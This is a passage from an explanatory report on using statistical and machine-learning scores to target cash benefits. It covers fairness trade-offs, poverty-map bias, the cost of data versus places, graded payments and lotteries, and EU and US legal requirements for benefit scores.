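Suppose precision and recall are both 60% in the rural and urban groups. The programme then selects each group in proportion to its poverty, but it gives places to 27% of non-poor rural households and only 4% of non-poor urban ones. This inequality may be tolerable in a cash programme, because it concerns who receives money by mistake. When an office uses a score to choose which claims to check, the same calculation gives the share of correct claims it flags. Honest claimants in the group with more errors would then be six times as likely to face a needless check.

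Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The company that developed COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were true, because the groups had different recorded reoffending rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

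*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that the two sides of such disputes want to know different things. An official sees a score and wants to know how likely the household is to be poor, while applicants already know whether they are poor and want to know how likely they are to be turned away. Measures of fairness can still conflict when they are based on how much people benefit. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) examined one regional homelessness system, using estimates from earlier research of how likely each household was to leave homelessness under different services. The measures conflicted because the services helped some groups more than others.

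### Group audits in Togo and Bangladesh

In Togo, Aiken and colleagues used the 2018–19 national survey to check the phone score for bias by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They subtracted each household's true consumption rank from its predicted rank. If the difference was consistently positive for a group, the score was ranking that group as richer than it was.

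The phone score did not wrongly exclude women systematically more often than men, and it did not cause significant extra exclusion for any ethnic group, religion or age group, though there were small differences in accuracy. The researchers also compared the share of each group that a method selected with the share that was among the poorest 29%. No method made these shares equal for every group, and the gaps were largest when a method selected whole areas. This is probably because some ethnic groups are concentrated in particular places, so selecting or rejecting an area affects most of a group.

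The phone score shares some of this weakness. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.42 with consumption when it used only information about where people made calls, compared with 0.46 when it used all the phone data. Much of the score's apparent information about individuals therefore reflects where they make calls.

The audit classified households by the traits of the household head and covered only those with matching phone records, so it could not detect women who were missing because they had no phone. In rural Togo, 33% of women and 71% of men owned a phone. A score can be fair to the women it ranks while the programme reaches far fewer women than men.

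In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues found clearer differences. They compared households with the same consumption per person, allowing for other traits, to see which ones each method favoured. A household one standard deviation larger was about 16 percentage points more likely to be selected by the proxy means test (PMT), a large effect in a programme that selected 21% of households. If the household head was one standard deviation older, the chance fell by about 5 points. Neighbours' choices, both in community meetings and in private ratings, made widows and widowers 11 to 12 points more likely to be selected, while the PMT did not favour them.

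The proxy means test (PMT) favours large households because they usually consume less per person. Household size is therefore a useful predictor, but the PMT overestimates the consumption of small households that are equally poor for other reasons. A poor elderly widow who lives alone has two traits that count against her. The survey answers used to train a PMT can add label bias in the same direction, as in Tanzania.

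The neighbours may have known about hardship that the consumption survey missed, or they may have thought widows deserved help for other reasons. The audit can't separate these explanations. It found no evidence that the meetings systematically excluded ethnic minorities or socially isolated households, although both the meetings and the phone score were slightly less accurate for minority households. The phone score also selected minority-headed households about 7 points less often, but the margin of error was about 14 points either way, so the result is consistent with either no bias or serious bias.

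### Poverty maps that misjudge town and country

Before anyone receives a score, an agency may use satellite images to decide which areas to include. Togo's government used a satellite-based poverty map to help choose the 100 cantons for rural Novissi. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested the method in ten countries. They trained a model on images and survey data from three quarters of each country's areas and used it to predict the wealth of the rest. The areas ranged from villages to large districts.

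The maps ranked areas well across whole countries, with correlations between predicted and true ranks of 0.71 to 0.83. The correlations were 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas alone and 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas alone. As with phone scores, much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from countryside, which is easy to do from images. A simulated programme for the poorest 20% of areas identified 54% to 71% of them nationally, but as few as 38% in one country's rural areas.

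Two kinds of error affected how much aid rural and urban areas received. The first was shrinkage, which made poor rural areas look richer and wealthy urban areas look poorer. In eight countries, including Nigeria, India and Peru, rural areas got 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have with accurate data. The second was treating buildings and roads as signs of wealth, which hides poor people in towns. This seems to have had the larger effect in the Philippines and the United States, where the simulated programmes gave rural areas 2 to 3 percentage points too much.

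No single correction works for both errors. Shifting all the rural and urban predictions to match their true averages helped in some countries, but it can make the problem worse where the maps already miss the urban poor. Setting separate rural and urban cut-offs brought the rural share close to the correct level in every country. Both methods need reliable records of which areas are rural. The corrections brought little or no improvement when the researchers used a satellite model to guess which areas were rural.

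More recent studies confirm the pattern. *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping* (Ru, Tennant and colleagues, 2026) found that models in East Africa overestimate welfare in poor and rural areas and underestimate it in richer, urban ones. Methods that account for location improved overall accuracy but barely helped where the models had done worst. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) reports a more successful correction, which almost eliminated shrinkage toward the mean in estimates of average wealth for regions with plenty of data. This could help a government divide money between regions, but it doesn't show which households within them are poor.

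### Whether near-identical households may be treated differently

Any programme that pays some households and refuses others has to separate households that are almost alike. Defenders of a cut-off can argue that this results from having too few places, and that a published rule at least applies to everyone. A caseworker who decides case by case also has to choose between similar households, and may favour a friend.

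This is a good defence of a line drawn on true living standards, but it is weaker when the line is drawn on estimates, because the difference between two households may be only an error. Dietrich and colleagues found many households in Tanzania and Malawi that had very similar recorded traits but differed in whether they were poor. They also found that switching between a linear regression and a more flexible model of about equal accuracy changed the result for 2.2% of households in Tanzania and 3.6% in Malawi. If one of those families were refused, an official could not give it a reason based on its needs.

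A score that is wrong about a family because of its traits will be wrong every time, and in every programme that uses the score. This weakens the reply that errors fall on people by chance, as in a lottery, because a lottery can be run again and a household that loses one may win the next. A family that the score repeatedly gets wrong has a stronger complaint than someone who loses a single draw. Lotteries near the cut-off and graded payments are possible remedies, but both have drawbacks.

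### Whether missing a poor household is the worse mistake

The argument for treating a missed poor household as the worse mistake is that money does more for people who have less. Dietrich and colleagues weight payments in the same way as the distributional characteristic index, but write ρ (rho) instead of ε for the strength of the preference for helping the poorest. Suppose a programme misses a household living on $1 per person a day and pays one living on $2.50 instead. If ρ is 0, a dollar counts equally for both households, so the mistake makes no difference. If ρ is 1, a dollar is worth 2.5 times as much to the missed household. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues used a ρ of 3, which would make a dollar worth about 16 times as much to that household.

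These weights can change which model does better. In Malawi, the flexible model classified 81% of households correctly and the linear regression 80%. But when Dietrich and colleagues simulated dividing a fixed budget among everyone each model classed as poor, the flexible model did worse on the weighted measure because its payments were smaller.

Inclusion errors matter too, because they can discredit the whole programme, especially when the recipients are visibly well off. This concern is weaker in a country like Togo, where the poorest 29% in the national survey lived on less than $1.17 a day, but 57% lived on less than $1.90. Many of the households that a programme for the poorest 29% includes by mistake are still poor by international standards, although including them is a ranking error and may take a place from someone poorer.

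### Whether separate cut-offs for groups are fair

The main objection to separate cut-offs is that two households with the same estimated need can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. In the rural and urban example, moving from a single cut-off to separate ones with equal recall takes places from 48 poor rural households and gives places to 30 poor urban ones. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes this as a tension between fairness constraints and people's welfare. There are also always more groups to consider, and a correction for region may widen a gap by age or family size, just as Amsterdam's correction for nationality widened the gap for full-time parents.

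Supporters can answer that a single cut-off is not neutral if the model has less information about one group. Poor traders did nothing to make their poverty hard to detect, and reserving places for them barely reduced the programme's accuracy. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports that the loss of accuracy is often small in practice. Even in the rural and urban example, allocating places in proportion to poverty reached only four fewer poor households than a single cut-off.

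An agency could also equalise recall by discarding useful information about the group it predicts well, but this would hurt farmers without helping traders. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) rules this out with a "first do no harm" principle. Its method considers only allocations that can't be improved for one group without hurting another, then selects the fairest of them. The agency must still decide what "fairest" means. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) also treats how to predict fairly and how to share scarce resources justly as separate questions.

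Separate cut-offs are easiest to justify when they correct a known measurement problem. If a good survey shows that 20% of traders are poor and the model places only 5% below the line, adjusting their cut-off brings the programme closer to its stated aim. Separate cut-offs are harder to justify when the groups really differ in poverty and the aim is to give them equal recall, because the agency then has to turn away people who are more likely to be poor than some it accepts.

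## What designers can change, and what it costs

Separate cut-offs mostly move places from one group to another. To miss fewer poor households overall, an agency has to pay for more places, improve the score or rely less on the score.

Take the programme with 200 places for the 200 poor households among 1,000, and a score with an R² of 0.5. It reaches 114 of them, a recall of 57%. A better score, with an R² of 0.7, would raise recall to about 68%. Keeping the old score and adding 100 places would raise it to about 72%. The two changes look similar, but they have very different effects on the budget. Suppose a full payment is $100:

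| Option | Total paid | Poor households reached | Money reaching poor households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 places, R² of 0.5 | $20,000 | 114 | $11,400 |
| 200 places, R² of 0.7 | $20,000 | 136 | $13,600 |
| 300 places at $100, R² of 0.5 | $30,000 | 144 | $14,400 |
| 300 places at $67, R² of 0.5 | $20,000 | 144 | $9,600 |

If the budget can grow, the extra places cost $10,000 and reach 30 more poor households, or about $330 per additional poor household. At that price, reaching the 22 extra households found by the better score would cost about $7,300, so the agency could reasonably spend up to $7 per household in the population on better data. With payments of $300, the limit would be about $22. But an agency may not be able to buy such a large improvement. In the Bangladesh test, the best and worst algorithms differed by only 0.05 in R².

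If the budget is fixed, adding places reaches more poor households but gives each of them less, and poor households as a group lose $1,800.

### The prediction-access ratio

In their 2025 study, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two options with a measure called the prediction-access ratio (PAR):

PAR = gain in recall from adding places ÷ gain in recall from raising R²

The two steps are usually the same size, such as places for another 10% of the population and an increase of 0.1 in R². In the example, the extra places raise recall by 15 percentage points and the better score raises it by about 5 points, so the ratio of the gains is nearly 3. The agency should add places if they cost less than about three times as much as the better score, and improve the score otherwise.

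The researchers prove that, under the recall formula's assumptions, the ratio is at least 1 for small steps if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and there are no more places than people in the target group. They think most current programmes roughly meet these conditions. The ratio becomes very large when places are very scarce, because a better score can't help people for whom there is no place.

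Better prediction matters most when R² is close to 0 or 1. Near 0, even a little useful information is a big improvement on a lottery. Near 1, if there are exactly enough places, a slightly better score removes many of the few remaining errors.

A ratio above 1 does not by itself justify adding places, because raising R² by 0.1 and adding places for 10% of the population can cost very different amounts. If the better score cost a quarter as much as the places, the agency in the example should buy the score, even though the places would raise recall by more.

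The German jobseeker data gave similar results. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a better model by shrinking all the real model's errors in proportion. The real model had an R² of 0.15. From that starting point, screening another 10% of jobseekers generally caught more people at risk of long-term unemployment than raising R² by 0.1. They also replaced the full model with a decision tree only four levels deep. The tree found 1% to 8% fewer of the people at highest risk, but it fits on one sheet of paper and caseworkers could easily explain it. An employment service could make up the loss by screening more people.

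These results assume that selecting someone outside the target group does no harm, so they fit the employment service better than a cash programme.

### Data, places and payment size in Ethiopia

In a 2026 follow-up, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues drop the assumption of normal distributions and work directly from survey data. In one case study, they simulate a cash programme using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. The simulated agency can spend money on interviewing more households, paying more households or making each payment larger.

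Interviews matter because an agency cannot rank a household it has no data on. In a review of proxy means test (PMT) registries, the median registry covered 21% of households. The simulation gives households without data the average estimate, so the programme in effect chooses among them at random if it reaches that part of the ranking. An interview costs $13 and a payment is $100, both adjusted for local prices.

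The researchers first counted how many poor households the programme reached. About a third of households were poor, meaning they lived below the poverty line of $3 a day. A small increase in the share of households paid raised this count much more than the same increase in the share interviewed, but it also cost about eight times as much. For a programme that had interviewed 20% of households and paid 5%, the larger gain was offset by the higher cost, so it was already spending its money efficiently. With a larger budget, it should interview and pay more households together, because if 20% of households have data and a third of those are poor, the agency can identify at most about 7% of all households as poor, however many it can pay.

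The advice changed when the researchers gave more weight to payments to poorer recipients. They used a standard formula, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), with ρ = 3, as in the Togo study. Under this formula, a dollar does about eight times as much good for a household as for one with twice the consumption. By this measure, the same programme should spend less on places and more on interviews, and much of any initial budget should go to data.

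Nothing about Ethiopia or the model had changed. The first measure counts all poor households equally, so reaching the poorest adds no more than reaching any other poor household. The second gives much more weight to reaching the poorest, which makes good data more valuable. An agency that reports only how many poor people it reaches will therefore tend to underinvest in finding the poorest.

With interviews fixed at 20% of households, the best plan by the same measure was to make larger payments to fewer households when the budget was small. Above a certain budget, the best plan switched abruptly to smaller payments to more households. The abrupt switch disappeared when the researchers also let the agency change the number of interviews.

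More data is not always worth buying. In a new German case study, researchers divided the data on jobseekers into five groups, such as their last job and their past contact with the employment agency. The record of past contact provided most of the benefit, and the other groups added little. The researchers had no cost figures, so they assumed that each group of data cost as much as places for another 5% of jobseekers. On that assumption, the agency should obtain the most useful records first and then spend on places.

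### When a cheaper, less accurate score does more good

In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues recorded what it cost to run each method they tested. PMT interviews cost $1.25 per household plus $6,300 for training and equipment. Community meetings cost $2.33 per household plus $19,300. Scoring another phone subscriber cost almost nothing. Both the PMT and the phone model also had to be trained on a consumption survey, which cost $46,600.

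The researchers then simulated programmes in Bangladesh and Togo with a fixed budget of $5 million. They subtracted the screening costs, divided the rest equally among the households each method selected, and valued the payments with the same formula and weight as in Ethiopia. In the table, 100% is the benefit of a perfect ranking that costs nothing.

| | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Households screened | 100,000 | 207,000 |
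| Share of households paid | 21% | 29% |
| Payment, PMT | $229 | $78 |
| Payment, phone score | $236 | $82 |
| Benefit, PMT | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Benefit, phone score | 45.1% | 68.1% |
| Benefit, random selection | 32.6% | 34.9% |

The proxy means test did more good than the phone score in Bangladesh, but slightly less in Togo. In Bangladesh, community meetings achieved 38.8%, and they cost more and were less accurate than the phone score.

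The Togo result is surprising because the PMT found 63% of the poorest households and the phone score found only 50%, while the money saved on interviews raised payments by only about 5%. Yet per dollar paid out, the PMT did only about 2% more good. This is probably because, with a ρ of 3, a few extremely poor households account for a large share of the total good, so which poor households a method finds matters more than how many.

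The paper puts the cost of a PMT interview in Togo at $4, the median in earlier studies, but its screening total of $311,650 matches a cost of $1.25 per interview. At $4, screening would cost about $880,000 and the phone score's lead would be wider.

The budget per household screened matters most, because interviews use up a large share of a small budget. If each interview costs $4, the phone score does more good than interviews when the budget is below $15 per household screened on the Bangladesh data, or below $51 on the Togo data. If an interview costs $1.25, these limits fall to $4 for Bangladesh and $31 for Togo.

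Aiken and colleagues applied the $15 and $51 limits to the cash assistance budgets of 95 countries. Ten countries were below both limits and 19 were between them. These 29 countries are the "up to 30%" for which the paper concludes that phone-based targeting could be the best choice. Using the Bangladesh figures alone, the share would be about 11%. The calculation uses each country's whole cash assistance budget and assumes the country screens every household. A single small programme that had to pay for its own national interviews would have much less money per household.

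Other assumptions favour one method or the other. The simulations cover a single round of payments, but an agency can reuse the same interviews for several years, which lowers the PMT's annual cost, though the data go out of date. The Togo figures also exclude households without matching phone records, about a third of the national sample, so they make the phone score look better than it is. But they also exclude the value of people's time, which would add about 9% to the cost of PMT interviews and 94% to the cost of community meetings for the households that attend.

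### Paying graded amounts

All these programmes use a score to decide whether or not a household gets a payment. If an agency instead varies the size of the payment with the score, a poor household whose living standard it overestimates may get too little rather than nothing.

Sahoo and colleagues worked out how to set such payments at the lowest cost. Their model estimates how widely consumption varies among households with the same traits, as well as the average. The payment is:

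payment = poverty line − q, or nothing if q is above the line

Here q is a low point in that range, such as the level that only 5% of households with those traits fall below. After the payment, at most 5% of households with any given set of traits are still poor.

Suppose the line is $2.15 a day, and two types of household both consume $2.50 per person on average. q is $1.40 for farm labourers with uncertain work and $2.00 for families with a steady wage. A cut-off on average consumption would refuse both. The graded rule pays the labourers $0.75 and the wage-earning families $0.15, because a labourer's family is more likely to be far below the line.

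The rule minimises the total poverty gap, which is the combined amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line. An extra dollar reduces the gap only if the recipient is still poor, so it reduces the gap most in the group with the highest remaining poverty rate. The agency therefore keeps adding money there until the rates are equal in all groups that receive payments. In the researchers' tests, minimising the gap cut the poverty rate at least as cheaply as targeting the rate directly, partly because targeting the rate requires estimates that are harder to make.

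The September 2026 version of the study covers 34 countries where 76% of the world's extremely poor people live, and estimates that reducing extreme poverty to 1% there would cost $211 billion a year. The 2025 version covered 23 countries and estimated $170 billion a year. Amounts marked "about" below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| How the money is paid | Yearly cost of reducing poverty to 1% in all 34 countries |
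|---|---|
| Exact amounts, with perfect knowledge of consumption | $52 billion |
| Graded amounts based on observable traits | $211 billion |
| One amount or nothing, based on the same traits | about $293 billion |
| The same amount to everyone in a country | about $370 billion |
| $2.15 a day to everyone | about $1.1 trillion |

Even the graded rule is expensive. Because the score is imperfect, missing very few people means that about three quarters of the money either goes to people who aren't poor or gives poor people more than they need to reach the poverty line.

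Payment size mattered more than how recipients were chosen. An ordinary proxy means test did about as well as the best all-or-nothing rule when the researchers used the data to set its payment. When they instead set the payment at 20% of poor people's average consumption, as real programmes often do, most recipients stayed below the poverty line, so no budget could reduce poverty very far.

At this scale, using household questionnaires instead of satellite images in Togo cost an extra $16 million but saved $272 million in payments. This result differs from the phone simulations mainly because of the size of the budget.

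These figures assume up-to-date surveys and leave out delivery costs and any effect of the payments on work or prices. The money must also come on top of what existing programmes spend. It averages 16% of a country's GDP, so many governments could not pay for it alone.

#### When the budget is small

Graded payments can also waste money if the agency trusts its estimates too much. The obvious formula pays the most to households with the largest estimated poverty gaps, but some of those gaps are overestimated by chance, so some large payments go to households that don't need them.

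Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, proves that if true incomes lie within a bounded range, another rule always does at least as well as this formula, and does better for some incomes. The proposed alternative first adjusts each estimate using its margin of error and the pattern of estimates across all households. Less certain estimates move further towards the typical value, so an extreme but uncertain estimate no longer leads to such a large payment.

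In simulations for nine African countries, the adjusted rule reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the obvious formula, with the same PMT and maximum budget. Yamin also compared each method's improvement with what was possible with perfect information, using a measure that gives more weight to large poverty gaps and penalises payments that lift people above the line. With an ordinary regression, the obvious formula achieved 14.6% of the possible improvement and the adjusted rule achieved 24.5%. The obvious formula achieved 20.7% with a flexible machine-learning model, so changing the payment rule helped more than changing the algorithm.

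The 1.8 figure comes from a comparison with a formula that concentrates money on the lowest estimates. Most programmes already pay every recipient the same amount, so the figure does not mean that a typical programme could nearly double its reach this way.

### Lotteries near the cut-off

An agency that pays only one amount could still select households partly at random, so that a tiny difference in scores doesn't decide who gets the benefit. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that fairness often requires some randomness, because everyone with a claim to a scarce good should have some chance of getting it. A strict cut-off gives households just above it no chance.

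Suppose the agency gives 100 of its 200 places to the households with the lowest estimates, and holds a lottery for the other 100 places among the next 200 households. At an R² of 0.5, the first 100 places reach 70 poor households. The next 200 households include 74 poor ones, and the lottery reaches 37 of them on average. The programme reaches an average of 107 poor households, compared with 114 if all 200 places went to the households with the lowest estimates.

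The lottery helps when the programme runs more than once. If the scores stay the same for three rounds, a strict cut-off misses the same 86 poor households every time. With a new lottery in each round, each of the 74 poor households in the lottery has a one in eight chance of missing out all three times, so about nine would. Another 56 have estimates too high to enter the lottery, so about 65 poor households would get nothing in any round, instead of 86.

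The main objection to a lottery is that it discards useful information. In this example, the chance that a household is poor falls from about 54% at the lower end of the lottery group to 25% at the upper end, yet every household in the group has the same chance of a place. A narrower group, or a lottery that favours households with lower estimates, would reduce this loss but would also help fewer of the households that the score repeatedly misses.

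Lotteries also make income less predictable. A family that wins a place in one round and loses it in the next may find it hard to plan, which matters more for a monthly benefit than for a single grant. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest when payments are one-off or several programmes share one score.

### Adding neighbours' knowledge

Neighbours may know about an illness or a failed business that no form records. A programme can use this knowledge by letting a community nominate candidates and then using a PMT to select among them. In an Indonesian experiment described in *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance*, communities nominated 1.5 times as many households as there were places. The PMT step can remove better-off nominees, but it can't add a poor family that its neighbours left out.

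The paper proposes having a few communities rank their households, then training a model to learn which traits they treat as signs of need. The agency would use the model to score households everywhere else. This would spare most communities the ranking meetings, which took half a day on average in Burkina Faso. The model would also estimate how much connections to local leaders improve a household's rank, and remove that advantage from the final scores.

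In data from Burkina Faso and Indonesia, communities often weighted traits very differently from a PMT, sometimes in the opposite direction. The new method had lower error rates in predicting community rankings than a PMT had in predicting household spending. Because the two methods predicted different things, the lower error rates do not show that the new one would miss fewer households with low consumption.

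In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues tested two ways of adding community rankings to the PMT. One replaced some of the households the PMT selected with households that community meetings had ranked as poorest. The other gave a model both the community rankings and the PMT traits. Neither reliably found more of the households with the lowest consumption than the PMT alone, so an agency concerned only with consumption would probably gain little from adding community meetings.

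Meetings may make a programme more acceptable. In a later survey of 1,100 Bangladeshi households, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community process fair than the phone-based one. However, they had been told almost nothing about how the phone method worked, and the payments differed greatly in size and timing. In randomised comparisons of community selection with PMTs, people in Indonesia were more satisfied with community selection, but people in Niger were more likely to see the PMT as legitimate.

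### Paying everyone, or everyone in a category

A universal benefit needs no poverty score. A category-based benefit, such as a pension or child benefit, replaces the score with a fact that officials can usually check. Nobody is denied either benefit because a model overestimated their living standard, and the agency doesn't need to update a ranking. Coverage can be almost complete, as with Georgia's universal pension. But a child benefit doesn't help a poor couple without children, and people can still miss out if their registration fails.

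The case against universal payments is strongest when the budget is fixed. In the example, dividing $20,000 equally among 1,000 households gives each $20. Poor households receive $4,000 in total, compared with $11,400 under the score. The 86 poor households that the score missed get $20 instead of nothing, while the 114 it found lose $80 each.

In 2018, Hanna and Olken compared targeted payments with universal ones, using data from Indonesia and Peru. They found that, for the same budget, targeted payments could do substantially more good despite errors in the proxy means test, because poor households received much larger amounts. In simulations for Togo's Novissi programme, every targeting method also did more good than an equal payment to all, provided the planner chose a suitable share of people to pay.

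Both results depend on the budget staying the same. Supporters of universal benefits argue that people are more willing to fund a programme that includes them. In the example, the budget would have to rise from $20,000 to $57,000 for poor households as a group to receive as much as they do under the score. Taxes could recover part of the money from better-off recipients, but Hanna and Olken point out that most households in poor countries pay no income tax.

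The comparison changes if a government sets a poverty target instead of a budget. Reducing extreme poverty to 1% in the 34 countries by paying everyone in a country the same amount would cost about 75% more than using graded payments, but only about 26% more than using the best all-or-nothing rule. To miss almost no poor people, an all-or-nothing programme has to pay many people who aren't poor, so its cut-off saves much less.

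The saving also depends on how common poverty is. In the surveys of the 34 countries, extreme poverty rates range from 1% in Mexico to 84% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In some of the poorest countries, universal payments cost little more than graded ones, because most people need the money. Where few people are poor, most of a universal budget goes to people who aren't poor. Removing Britain's heating-cost cut-off was expensive for a similar reason, at least by the official measure of fuel poverty.

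An agency can also combine the two approaches. With $20,000, it could pay all 1,000 households $10 and give another $50 to the 200 with the lowest scores. The 114 poor households among those 200 would get $60 each, and the other 86 poor households would get $10 each. Every poor household would get something, but as a group they would receive $7,700, which is $3,700 less than if the agency used the score alone.

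## What the law requires of benefit scores

An agency that doesn't count the people it misses has little reason to fund more places, collect better data or set a fairer cut-off. A full count would measure exclusion error at the cut-off the agency uses, break the results down by group, and include people who never applied. No general law in the European Union or the United States clearly requires such a count for benefit scores. United Nations guidance on the right to social security comes closest, but it is not binding.

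### Which scores the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The examples of high-risk systems on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page cover most uses of a benefit score. They include systems that rank applications when money is short, share out limited home-care hours or flag claims for a fraud check. Such systems are high-risk even if they only make recommendations to a caseworker. According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Commission was still consulting on its draft guidelines for these systems.

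The EU AI Act exempts some systems that do narrow procedural tasks, such as translating an application, from its high-risk category. But under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. A poverty score uses personal data to estimate someone's economic situation, so it should not qualify for the exemption.

Some scores may still fall outside the Act, which covers only AI systems. Guidelines that the Commission published in February 2025 exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression from the definition of an AI system. A traditional PMT is a linear regression, and the French checking score is a logistic one, so agencies could dispute whether the Act applies to these scores. Excluding them would be odd, because a regression often misses about as many poor households as a more complicated algorithm. A poverty map that rules out a whole district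 may also fall outside the Act, because it doesn't assess individual people. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, FRA (2025), warns that unclear classification could create loopholes.

The Commission also does not treat tools for finding people who may need support as high-risk, as long as nobody uses the results to exclude people or decide their priority. An agency can therefore search for people who have not claimed without taking on all the high-risk duties.

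### When the duties apply

The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The law firm Lewis Silkin calls the postponement the most consequential change in the amendments.

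Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use by December 2027 comply, unless they significantly change the design first. This could encourage an agency to keep an old model, even though proxy means tests (PMTs) lose accuracy as they age. Rebuilding the model could count as a design change, but replacing the household data may not.

### What the AI Act would reveal about exclusion

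The Act divides duties between a provider, which develops the system, and a deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own score is both provider and deployer.

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and the measures used. The article doesn't specify which measure to use or set a minimum level. In the earlier example of 1,000 households, a provider could truthfully report an accuracy of 83% for a score that misses 43% of poor households.

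Recall depends on the cut-off, which an outside provider may not know. The agency would have to calculate recall itself after setting its budget, and Article 15 doesn't require it to.

The rules on group results are stronger, but the public may not see the figures. Annex IV requires the technical documentation, which is for supervisors, to give the system's accuracy for specific groups. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include group performance only "when appropriate". Annex VIII requires providers of benefit systems to submit those instructions to an EU database, but it doesn't list error rates as a separate item. National equality bodies can ask supervisors for the technical documentation when they need it for their work.

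Article 10 requires providers to state what they assume the training data measure, look for biases and identify gaps. A provider that used jail bookings as a sign of housing need would have to state that assumption. The data must also be representative enough of the people on whom the agency intends to use the system. If those people are applicants, data that represent applicants may be enough, even if many poor people never apply.

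The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the best opportunity to count non-applicants. Before first using a high-risk system, a public agency must describe its planned use, the groups it is likely to affect, the harm they could suffer and how they can complain. The agency must send the results to a supervisor and put a summary in the database. Poor people who never apply could be one of the affected groups, but the article doesn't mention them or require any figures. FRA's interviews suggest that many agencies would struggle, because many developers and users of high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. The Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template for these assessments, which could include a question about exclusion error.

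Article 26 requires the agency to monitor the running system, assign competent staff to oversee it and tell people that the agency is using it to help decide their case. The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A household survey that could show who was missed may take place a year or more after the decisions, so an agency that deletes its logs after six months could lose records it needs to compare the survey with its decisions.

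Data on ethnic origin, religion and health have special legal protection, which makes it hard to check whether a score misses more people in one group than another. The 2026 amendments allow agencies that use high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and they follow strict safeguards. But the amendments state that this permission creates no duty to check. They also bar other parties from accessing the protected data, which could prevent outside researchers from repeating an agency's test. Age and household size do not have this protection, so agencies have less excuse for not reporting results by those traits.

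### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

While the AI Act's main duties are on hold, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a benefit usually has such an effect. But a national law can authorise these decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

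Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply to a decision even if a member of staff is involved at the end. The German company SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, but it refused to disclose how it weighted the information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

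The case was about credit, but the same reasoning could cover a benefit score that one agency calculates and another nearly always follows. Caseworkers' power to overrule a score would then not be enough to avoid Article 22 if they rarely used it.

The Court added to the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people can ask how a company actually used their data to reach a result, and that a complicated formula is not an adequate answer. A refused applicant could use such an explanation to find out that the score relied on a wrong income figure or counted a car they sold years ago.

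Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a similar right to ask what part the system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that this right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so it is unclear how far people can use the right before December 2027.

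None of these rights gives people an exclusion rate. An explanation can show why one household got its score, but not how many poor households with similar traits the model also rejects. A person who never applied may have no decision to ask about.

### Federal guidance and the right to a hearing in the United States

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued instructions on AI to US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, which can include decisions about benefits. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

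A federal agency could measure exclusion error as part of this testing, but the memorandum doesn't specifically require it. The instructions largely don't cover state systems such as Michigan's MiCARA, because they apply to federal agencies. States decide most individual claims for SNAP and Medicaid.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution bars state officials from ending a person's welfare payments without first giving notice of the reasons and a chance to be heard. This protection applies only to people with a legal claim to the benefit. Someone who is entitled to food assistance under the rules has a strong claim, but an applicant who ranks too low for one of 200 places in a programme may have none. The right to a hearing could therefore be weakest in programmes that use a quota.

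The right to due process can apply to the formula behind a benefit decision as well as to the notice, as the Idaho case *K.W. v. Armstrong* shows. The state used a formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, which limited how much care they could get at home and in the community. When some budgets fell, the notices did not properly explain why. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting recipients from the cuts. In 2016, a district court ruled that the formula violated recipients' right to due process because it produced arbitrary results. According to the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, which brought the case, officials had discarded about two thirds of their records as unreliable before creating the formula.

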